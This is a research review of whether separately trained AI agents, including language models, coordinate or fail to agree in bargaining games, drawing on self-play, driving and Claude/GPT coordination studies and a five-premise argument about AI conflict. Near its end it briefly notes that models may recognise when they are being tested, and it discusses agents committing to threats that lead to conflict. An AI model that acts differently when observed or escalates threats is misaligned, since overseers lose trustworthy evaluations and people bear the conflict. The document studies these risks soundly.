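Agents trained from scratch share only the rules of the game, so nothing leads two training runs to the same convention. Agents that start from records of human behaviour have more in common. If the people in those records already coordinate in one way, two developers may independently train agents that do the same. For example, the Diplomacy agent that started from human games did much better than DORA when playing with agents that also started from human games.

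Shared data should help most with conventions where nobody prefers one option over another, such as which side of the road to drive on. It should help less with conventions about who gets the larger share, because people also disagree about those.

### How a few observations select a convention

*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) is an early statement of the idea. An agent that will join an existing group has a simulator of the game and a few observations of what group members did in particular situations. These are too few to copy a whole policy from, but Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that the group is playing some equilibrium, so the agent only has to find out which one.

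In a small game, the agent could list every equilibrium and pick the one that best fits the observations. In larger games this takes too long, so the researchers use self-play and add a term to what each policy maximises:

expected reward + λ × (sum of log π(a | s) over the observations)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the observed action *a* in situation *s*, and λ sets the weight of the observations. The added term moves the policies towards the group's convention, and the policies learn through self-play how to act in the situations that nobody recorded.

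Shared data can give agents a common norm even if its influence on them is weak. In the demand game with two possible demands, 4 and 6, a small difference in the players' starting probabilities decided who got the larger share. A few observations of a first player demanding 4 could reverse that difference, and the same learning process would then end with the first player demanding 4 and the second demanding 6. Two developers using the same observations would reach the same division from different seeds, as long as the effect of the observations outweighed the chance differences between their runs.

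Lerer and Peysakhovich analyze games in which a player gains more from following a convention the more closely its partner follows it. They prove that initializing learning with the observed actions never shrinks the set of starting points that lead to the group's equilibrium, and that some observations enlarge it. The proof covers a simpler learning rule, in which the players take turns switching to their best reply.

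They also tested the method in a traffic game with ten agents on a grid. Across 20 runs of ordinary self-play, some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right, and an agent from one kind of group did badly in the other. Twenty observations, two per agent, were enough for the new method to learn the correct side. Imitating the same observations without self-play produced an agent that drove poorly.

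In a second game, a speaker had 20 symbols for naming three landmarks, which allows at least 6,840 incompatible codes (20 × 19 × 18). Listeners trained separately from their speakers could not understand them, but a fairly small number of observations fixed this. The third game was a Stag Hunt, in which two players earned 5 each by catching a stag together or 1 by picking a plant alone. Agents trained by ordinary self-play never learned to hunt together, but agents that had observed hunters often did. Observations can therefore lead training to an equilibrium that it would hardly ever find alone.

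In all three games, the observations came from the same group that the agent would join, and that group had a single stable convention. Once an agent knew the convention, it had no reason to resist it. Lerer and Peysakhovich leave games with partly conflicting interests to future work.

### Driving policies held close to a human model

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* uses human data in a similar way, but with much larger policies. The researchers trained a network to imitate recorded human driving in one city, such as Boston. They then improved it by self-play in a simulator built from a map of another city, such as Singapore. Vehicles earned a reward of 1 for reaching their goal and lost 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. A further penalty discouraged the policy from abandoning actions that the imitation model gave a high probability.

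The researchers trained five seeds and tested all 25 pairings of them at several stages of training. For the move from Boston to Singapore, the success rate at the least successful stage was 87.3 per cent when all vehicles came from the same seed and 87.2 per cent when they came from different seeds. At the most successful stage, both rates were 94.3 per cent. For the moves from Singapore to Boston and to Pittsburgh, the two rates never differed by more than half a percentage point.

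The researchers credit the imitation model and the penalty for this, but the experiment can't confirm it because they did not report cross-play for agents trained from scratch. Those agents reached their goals about 99 per cent of the time in self-play, and they may have been just as compatible with agents trained from other seeds. The map already included the direction of traffic, whereas the agents in Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic game had to settle on a side of the road themselves.

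Conventions also had little chance to matter in the test scenes. The median Singapore scene began with three vehicles, and in the median scene only half the vehicles were moving. After training, 7.7 per cent of attempts there failed, mostly by running out of time, and collisions played a part in only 0.7 per cent of attempts. Two vehicles at a narrow gap have a small conflict over which goes first, but the success rate records only whether each arrived within nine seconds, not which one waited.

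In a separate test, one trained vehicle drove among vehicles that replayed recorded human journeys, and its success rate fell. The researchers attribute this to the recorded vehicles being unable to react, so a merge that depended on another driver making room would fail. The test therefore provides little evidence about how the policy would interact with a human driver who could react, or with another company's vehicle.

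### Programs written by language models

Language models learn from overlapping collections of human text, so they are a natural place to look for inherited conventions. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, each model received the rules of a cooperative game and had up to two hours to write, test and revise a program that plays it. Each model did this in six fresh sessions with differently worded prompts. It could not see the programs from its other sessions, but was told to write one that would do well with them. Programs from different sessions then played together in pairs, with 1,024 games per pair.

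The table compares some of the results with those of ordinary self-play agents. Each pair of numbers gives the score with a partner from the same run, then the score with a partner from another run.

| Game | Self-play agents | Language model | Its programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked, small layout | 145, −81 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 174, 172 |
| Overcooked, wide layout | 194, −30 | Claude Opus 5 | 209, 120 |
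| Yokai, nine cards | 7.5, 1.6 | GPT-6 Astra | 7.5, 7.3 |
| Hanabi | 24.53, 15.63 | GPT-6 Astra | 19.69, 19.43 |

In most cases, the programs performed only slightly worse when their partners changed. The second row is an exception, and in Hanabi the programs were compatible but played less well than the best neural networks.

The same network wrote the programs in all six sessions, so the sessions are not equivalent to six separate training runs. The researchers therefore also paired programs written by different models, including models from different companies. In Overcooked and Yokai, these pairs scored higher than the best earlier methods had when agents trained by the same method from different seeds played together. The most successful pairing was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

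The models' shared background was not enough to produce this result. When the researchers told the same models to maximise their score in self-play, the gap between self-play and cross-play widened, and it was larger for more capable models. A model that can write a compatible program can also write a highly specialised one, so compatibility depends heavily on what its developer asks for.

It is unclear how much the shared text contributed. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six Overcooked layouts, so it had probably not memorised solutions to them. The researchers accept that general knowledge from pretraining may help independently written programs to coordinate, but did not measure its effect.

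### Two natural conventions for one light bulb

Shared knowledge can also support more than one convention. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested older language models in nine small games with a shared reward. In one, Alice sees a cat or a dog and can switch on a light for Bob, who sees only the light and must guess the animal. A correct guess scores 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can instead take a 5-point penalty to remove the wall between them, which guarantees a total of 5. Switching on the light could mean either "cat" or "dog", and both codes work equally well.

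Five models each wrote programs for both roles, Alice and Bob. The programs averaged 9.75 when the same program played both roles, 2.41 when paired with a program from a different session of the same model, and −0.51 when paired with a program by a different model.

Many programs did not choose their code at random. Some put each pair of options in order and matched the first animal, cat, with "on". Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, and matched cat with "off". Each rule looks natural by itself, but with a German description the first rule would match dog with "on", because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

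In another of the nine games, the same habit worked very well. The first player holds card 1 or 2 and can signal it with A or C, or play B for a safe 8. Again, two codes are equally good, each worth 10. Almost every program used A for 1 and C for 2, and programs by different models averaged 9.53. A method that ignored the labels would have had to take the safe 8.

Hayler and colleagues then gave the models a short written definition of good coordination, with an instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions. Programs by different models then averaged 4.46 in the game with the light but only 7.10 in the game with the cards. The definition stopped the models from relying on a code that others might not share, but it also discouraged them from using a shared one.

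The two language-model studies differ in ways that help reconcile their scores. Hayler and colleagues' models wrote each program in one attempt, while the newer models could test and revise theirs. Overcooked also lasts long enough for a program to detect that its partner is following another convention and adjust during play, whereas the game with the light ends after one guess.

Neither study tests bargaining, because the players share one score and a program loses nothing by adopting its partner's convention.

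### Language models with conflicting interests

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had two Llama models and two Qwen models play Battle of the Sexes, also called Bach or Stravinsky. The player in seat A prefers to meet at the opera, and the player in seat B prefers to meet at the football. Each of the 12 ordered pairings of different models played ten runs of 50 rounds, so these games matched separately trained models.

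When the models had to answer without reasoning first, 11 of the 12 pairings met mostly or always at the opera, regardless of which model was in seat A. The model in seat B kept choosing the opera, although its prompt listed a higher payoff for football. These agents avoided the breakdown seen with LOLA without having trained together, but they did not alternate between the opera and football.

The opera was also the first option in the prompt, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos point out that they cannot tell whether the models favour the first option or seat A. If they favour the first option, two developers who list the options in different orders could produce agents that never choose the same one. If they favour seat A, the order is harmless, but both agents need to know which of them is in seat A. Either way, the model in seat B earns less for no reason its principal would consider fair.

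The player in seat B may not keep deferring. When a model played a copy of itself and reasoned before answering, the copy in seat B began to press for football, and the two coordinated less reliably.

Whether models follow an inherited norm can also depend on how a game is worded. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with moves called "Cooperate" and "Defect", the three larger models cooperated with copies of themselves in every round. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos renamed the moves "Circle" and "Square" but kept the same payoffs, cooperation fell to between 36 and 52 per cent. A norm that depends on familiar words may not carry over to a negotiation that two developers describe differently.

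Models from different developers also vary in how often they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Cooperation rates ran from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Those two models never played each other. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other, copies of themselves, and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. The other nine, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only fixed strategies. Some of the difference between the extremes may therefore come from facing different opponents. But the range is still wide among the sixteen, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash at 56.8 per cent.

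Rates also changed between model generations, falling from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano and rising from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Affonso attributes the differences mainly to how each developer trains its models after pretraining, though the data can't establish the cause. If that is right, a developer can easily alter or remove a disposition that its model inherited from people.

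The same sixteen models were much more alike in the Nash demand game. Their average demands against each other ranged from 32 to 51 per cent of the pie and did not depend on how cooperative they were elsewhere. Two models at the top of that range would together demand 102 per cent, and two at the bottom 64 per cent. On these averages, the models would more often leave part of the pie unclaimed than ask for too much, although individual rounds may still have broken down. Agents trained from scratch by self-play can settle on any division, but human text contains an obvious answer for two equal players, which is an equal split. The models' similar demands are the best evidence here that models from separate training runs can inherit a norm for dividing gains.

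### When people follow different norms

Shared data mainly reduces bargaining failures that come from arbitrary conventions. It can also help agents agree on how to divide the gains when nearly everyone in the data would divide them the same way. Where people in the data disagree about the division, the agents learn that disagreement too.

Suppose that 60 per cent of the people in a dataset would meet at B and 40 per cent at S, and that two developers use it for training. If each training run adopts one of the two norms at random in those proportions, the two runs match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, hardly better than a coin flip. If every run adopts the majority's norm, they always match.

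The second developer's data might instead come from another population, in which 60 per cent prefer S. Runs that choose a norm at random, in proportion to their own data, then match 48 per cent of the time. Runs that adopt the majority norm in their own data never match, even though the two populations differ only mildly.

The driving study contains a real case of two populations with different norms. A model that had only imitated Boston drivers tended to keep right in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, and some of its vehicles collided head-on. Self-play on Singapore's map corrected this. Both norms work, and companies from both cities can accept the local one because nobody loses by following it. Two companies negotiating a price usually have nothing like location to settle which norm applies, and any rule for choosing between their norms will favour one of them.

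A principal also has a reason to change the bargaining norm its agent has inherited from shared data. Retraining a negotiator to insist on a larger share may benefit the principal if the other side's agent is likely to give way, whereas retraining a car to drive on the other side of the road would only cause crashes. The same incentive creates the game of Chicken between rigid and flexible agents.

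An incomplete common norm can still help agents, depending on the rules of the negotiation. In the Bargaining Table game, each player loses a fifth of the value of any contested disk. For example, two players might be dividing ten disks worth 1 each, with norms that both assign four disks to each player but differ on the last two, which each player's norm assigns to that player. Together the players gain 8 from the settled disks and lose 0.8 on the contested ones, so they keep 72 per cent of the attainable total. If each player instead had to make a single demand covering all ten disks, both would ask for six and get nothing. Shared data is therefore more useful when agents can settle a negotiation item by item.

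Principals who know that their norms differ could write down a common one instead of relying on shared data to supply it. Language models can already turn written conventions into working policies. In Hanabi, programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 14.87 points when paired with a bot that follows conventions used by human players. When the model was given a description of those conventions, its programs averaged 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. If the norm determines how gains are divided, though, the principals would have to bargain over what it says.

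## The argument that separately built AI systems will fail to agree

Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems, and the people they act for, can reach mutually beneficial outcomes when their interests partly conflict. Alignment research is about whether a system does what its own principal wants. Two aligned agents can still fail to agree, as the utilitarian and inequity-averse agents did in Bach or Stravinsky. Some researchers expect much more capable systems to fail in the same way. Their argument has five premises.

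1. Different principals train their agents separately.
2. These agents will face bargaining problems with several defensible outcomes.
3. Training does not lead the agents to select the same outcome.
4. The agents cannot repair the mismatch once they meet.
5. Their principals do not settle the matter beforehand.

If all five premises hold, the agents lose gains that both could have had, and conflict may follow when the stakes are high. The premises need not hold in every encounter, since a rare failure could still do serious harm.

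In 2021, Stastny and colleagues described the basic case, in which two companies separately train AI systems to negotiate on their behalf and deploy them without coordinating. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, extends the case to systems powerful enough to transform society and asks whether their developers would coordinate in time. In June 2026, DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, described how capable agents could commit themselves to incompatible demands. These accounts are not independent, because the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with conflict between AI systems, published the last two, and three of the first study's six authors were affiliated with it.

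### Who trains the agents and what they bargain over

Most groups of interacting agents today have a single principal, according to *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in the field. Premise 1 fails for these groups, because one principal can train or instruct all of its agents to work together. But the foundation also says agents from different organisations are beginning to interact. In *Scaling AI Safety Research for a Multi-Agent World* (2026), Google DeepMind expects millions of such agents to negotiate and transact with each other soon.

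Different principals may still use the same trained system. Torges considers whether a third party might develop a bargaining module so good that every developer adopts it. Copies of one module would use the same conventions, which would prevent accidental mismatches. But each developer could still instruct its copy to hold out for a larger share.

A sceptic could object to premise 2 that companies usually bargain over money, which makes many disputes easier to resolve. Suppose the payoffs in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky are dollars and the players can pay each other. They should then always meet at B, which earns 5 in total instead of 4, and the first player can compensate the second. But they still have to agree on the payment, so they face a demand game with a pie of 5. An equal split is the obvious answer when the players' positions are equal, but less so when one has contributed more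 or has better alternatives. Stastny and colleagues compare this to climate policy, where disagreements about fairness make international cooperation harder.

### Whether training selects the same outcome

The experiments support premise 3 for agents that learn from scratch by self-play. The case is weaker for language models, which learn some common conventions from human text. Current models may also be too accommodating to deadlock often. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and Bayesian agents in the same bargaining game. The Bayesian agents pursued the largest gains and often rejected offers, while people made concessions for fairness. The language models accepted most offers.

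An agent that accepts most offers rarely causes a breakdown. Torges doubts that developers would tolerate an agent that accepts any deal, because its partners could exploit it. Once agents start refusing some offers, bargaining can fail again. No experiment has tested this prediction about developers. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* raises the possibility that current models cooperate only because they are not very good at pursuing goals. If so, their cooperation is weak evidence of how more capable agents will behave.

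*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this weakness. Language-model agents could accurately model what the other side wanted but did not reliably use this to get better deals, and the opening offers largely determined the final agreements. If this holds more widely, principals could easily gain an advantage by telling their agents to open with a high demand. Two agents with that instruction would start further apart.

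Torges also extends premise 3 from norms to beliefs. Two agents could share a standard of fairness but start with different assumptions about each other. One might then make a threat it will carry out, which the other takes for a bluff. These assumptions might depend on the random starting weights or on the partners each agent trained with. The LOLA and amTFT experiments assumed that each agent knew the other's rewards, which excluded much of this problem.

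Torges cites research on the ultimatum game as an analogy for separate training. In this game, one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Average offers by Western university students usually ranged from 42 to 48 per cent, while those in 15 small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. However, a review of such experiments found systematic cultural differences only in how people responded to offers. Evidence that people from different cultures cooperate less well with each other is weaker still, and distrust of strangers could also explain it.

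### Whether reasoning agents can repair the mismatch

The frozen policies in the LOLA experiment could not learn about a new partner, but more capable agents can. Kang (2026) makes the best case against premise 4 in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*. Kang proves that, under certain conditions, agents in an infinitely repeated game eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium without special training. The agents need to predict their partners' behaviour from past moves, and their play must become nearly optimal given those predictions.

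Kang tested this with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open language model, in five games, including Battle of the Sexes (Bach or Stravinsky). Two fresh copies of the model played each other without communicating. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds, then had a 75 per cent chance of continuing after each round.

The agents used one of three methods. Some chose their moves directly, with the model's reasoning switched off. Others predicted the partner's next move and responded to it. The rest inferred the partner's whole strategy and simulated how different plans would fare against it. In some tests, the prompt also described turn-taking as the target pattern and encouraged each agent to expect its partner to follow it. The table gives results for rounds 190 to 200, averaged over 20 games.

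| Method | Met at either concert, payoffs known | Followed the target, payoffs known | Followed the target, payoffs unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose directly | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Predict, then respond | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Infer a strategy and plan | 100% | 100% | 78.6% |

The first column is not evidence that reasoning produced the agreement, because agents that chose directly did just as well. Both players were also copies of the same model, so this is closer to self-play than to cross-play. A pair that always met at the same concert would match a turn-taking pattern about half the time, so the pairs that scored zero must have done something else, such as alternating in the opposite order.

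Kang also does not report how much the agents lost before they agreed. Games lasted 203 rounds on average, so the measurements come almost at the end. A pair that failed to meet in any of the first 189 rounds and then met every time would still score 100 per cent.

The first column also doesn't show which player gave way, because it counts a meeting at either concert as a success. In the tests with a target, the prompt settled this by telling both players to take turns. Kang did this to find out whether agents could carry out a particular equilibrium once they had reason to expect it. But premise 5 assumes that the principals will not do what this prompt did.

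The theorem has similar limits. It requires each agent to assign some initial probability to its partner's actual strategy, which is harder to ensure when the partner comes from an unfamiliar developer. It doesn't limit how long the agents take to reach equilibrium, and the equilibrium may be as wasteful as independent randomizing in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. An agent that learns to respond well will also give way to a partner that never changes its strategy, so the principals still face the game of Chicken in choosing between rigid and flexible agents.

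DiGiovanni's model allows for important negotiations that happen only once, where agents can't learn from past rounds. Two agents, Alice and Bob, start with a preparatory phase. Each can bind itself to a bargaining procedure, or to a limit such as never accepting less than half. Each can also look for information about the other's commitments or develop new ways to commit. The phase ends when each knows exactly which procedure the other has chosen. They then state their demands and, if these are compatible, divide the resource. If the demands are incompatible, as when Alice has locked in a demand for 50 per cent and Bob one for 70, each does what it planned to do if bargaining failed, which could mean leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict.

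An agent's procedure can depend on the other agent's procedure. For example, Alice might demand everything if she can prove that Bob would eventually accept, and otherwise insist on at least half. More intelligence doesn't necessarily prevent a clash, because each agent may have to commit before it knows what the other will do. An agent may even refuse to learn of the other's commitment, so that the other gains nothing by committing first.

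The model shows how bargaining could fail but not how often. It assumes that all commitments are credible and that neither side has private information, and it leaves out the choices of human developers. A follow-up, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "equilibrium"*, argues that researchers should ask what AI bargainers would plausibly believe about each other instead of what would happen in equilibrium.

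Agents might also use reasoning to agree on a common standard before making demands. Stastny and colleagues suggest training them to deliberate together about the axioms behind different bargaining solutions. Torges accepts that many advanced systems might be reasonable enough to do this, but sees no guarantee that training will favour it. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* adds that even arbitrarily capable agents may start from different beliefs or take different approaches to problems too large to compute fully.

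### Whether principals will settle it first

Torges argues that developers are better placed to settle the matter than their agents will be, because they know less about who will benefit. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, for example, suppose two developers choose a common norm before they know which seats their agents will fill. A developer whose agent will take the first seat with probability *p* expects 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* from always meeting at B and 2 from always meeting at S, so it prefers B if *p* is above one third. The other developer's agent takes the first seat with probability 1 − *p*, so both prefer B if *p* is between one third and two thirds. They disagree only if one developer's agent has more than a two-thirds chance of taking the first seat.

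Some developers will expect their agents to take one side of a negotiation more often than the other. For example, a company that sells negotiating software mainly to landlords knows that its agents will usually represent landlords. Other developers will learn more about their positions as deployment approaches.

A developer that knows its position can hold out for the norm it prefers. Torges treats the choice of a norm as a game of Bach or Stravinsky between developers. If one developer sees that the other has already committed, its best response is to follow. In a close race, they may commit to conflicting norms at about the same time. If they release a series of new versions, each has a reason to refuse agreement for a while in the hope that the other will adapt. With the payoffs used here, a developer gains by holding out for ten rounds if the other side then gives way and more than ten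 rounds remain.

Developers could negotiate through standards bodies or test their systems against each other before release. They probably could not standardise an agent's bargaining rules directly, because these may exist only implicitly in the trained policy. Torges suggests standardising training rewards and environments instead, or writing common guidelines for systems that follow natural-language instructions. DiGiovanni mentions putting strong norms of impartiality into an auditable model spec, a document that sets out how a model should behave. But impartiality alone would not be enough, because the utilitarian and egalitarian criteria are both impartial and still conflict.

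A standard that specifies a particular outcome largely enforces itself, since an agent that departs from it while others follow it gets nothing. A standard that requires agents to be flexible does not, because a developer can gain by making its agent favour the developer's preferred norm. Regulators could require every new system to work with existing ones, but the first developer to deploy would then choose the norm. Torges warns that this could make developers race harder.

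Antitrust law may also restrict coordination between companies, sometimes for good reason. A common rule for dividing gains could amount to an agreement on prices, and customers benefit when pricing algorithms fail to collude. Developers could avoid bargaining between their systems by building a joint one. Torges tentatively thinks this would be better for society but expects it to be harder to govern. The developers would still have to agree on how much weight the joint system gives to each developer's goals.

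The operators of platforms where agents meet could also help. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes CoopEval, a 2026 benchmark in which six language models played five games, most of them social dilemmas, under different rules. On a scale from 0 for universal defection to 1 for the cooperative outcome, the models averaged 0.072 without any added rules. Repeated play raised the average to 0.587, the option of delegating to a mediator raised it to 0.695, and contracts that tied payments to the players' actions raised it to 0.801. Information about players' past behaviour helped less, raising the average to at most 0.321.

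These rules make agreements easier to keep, but the players still have to choose one. Tewolde reports a theorem that any of the four mechanisms can sustain an outcome in equilibrium if every player strictly prefers it to some Nash equilibrium of the original game. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, both players prefer either always B or always S to randomizing independently. Both outcomes therefore qualify, and the theorem does not determine which one the players will choose.

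### From lost gains to conflict

The experiments support the claim about lost gains more strongly than the claim about conflict. Agents that go to different concerts earn nothing, but they cannot attack each other. Conflict also requires at least one side to carry out a threat that leaves both worse off.

In Torges's example, two AI systems are dividing a territory. One makes a single offer, and if the other rejects it, they go to war. The second may reject a low offer even though war is worse for both, because it has a commitment to refuse unfair offers, which protects it from exploitation. It could have acquired this commitment through training, by imitating people, or from its developers. The two sides might fight a limited war and then return to negotiation, but highly destructive weapons or irrevocable commitments could prevent this.

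Torges compares this with the Cuban missile crisis, when the American and Soviet governments came close to a nuclear war that both would have considered a catastrophe. The crisis shows that a shared aversion to war does not make bargaining safe. But it ended in a settlement, so it also suggests that the danger of war can push the parties to agree.

The game of Chicken between rigid and flexible agents supports this second point. If each player also loses *c* when both are rigid, the probability that a player is rigid in the mixed equilibrium falls to (*a* − *b*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + 2*c*), where *a* and *b* are, as before, its payoffs under its own norm and its partner's. With *a* at 2 and *b* at 1, raising *c* from 0 to 10 cuts the share of pairings that break down from one in nine to 0.2 per cent. At high stakes, raising *c* further reduces the frequency of conflict proportionally more than it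 increases the loss from each conflict.

That result depends on each player correctly judging how likely the other is to be rigid, and the harm conflict would cause may make each too confident that the other will give way. DiGiovanni's model allows for this because it does not assume that agents have accurate beliefs about each other's commitments. The LOLA and amTFT experiments did not test such beliefs, so predicting conflict from lost gains is an extrapolation.

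### How the field ranks the problem

The Cooperative AI Foundation stated in *Research Grants 2025* (2025) that the most important cooperation failures occur between agents with different objectives, and that it was much less likely to see a large impact in work on fully cooperative settings. This favours research on bargaining over research on games like Hanabi, but the foundation gave its highest priority to the broader work of understanding and evaluating the capabilities and tendencies that affect whether agents cooperate.

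*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), the main survey of the field's risks, divides failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and lists commitment problems among seven risk factors. It has no separate category for bargaining failure, which can be miscoordination when agents merely choose incompatible actions, or conflict when they punish each other.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's priorities for 2026 are similarly broad. Its funding call, for up to $10 million, covers test environments, the behaviour of agent networks, infrastructure for identity, reputation and commitment, and oversight. Work on bargaining could fit under several of these areas, but none is specifically about it. In September, the foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, based on a workshop with the Brookings Institution, called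 for tests of how agents from different organisations behave together, including whether they come into conflict. It also proposed using procurement standards to encourage cooperation. A large buyer could use such standards to require a published bargaining norm, though it would have an incentive to choose one that favours buyers.

Bargaining is more central to the Center on Long-Term Risk's work. According to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), one of its two research streams concerns safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every side better off, whatever their original strategies.

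Researchers also disagree about how to study the problem. *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, a Cooperative AI Foundation article, argues that toy games with current language models cannot provide robust evidence about advanced agents, partly because small changes in wording alter the models' behaviour and partly because the models may recognise that they are being tested. It recommends measuring separate properties instead, such as whether an agent can recognise existing norms, compute approximate equilibria, look for Pareto improvements and avoid exploitation. Researchers could then use simulated games to check whether agents with particular properties reach the outcomes expected from those properties.
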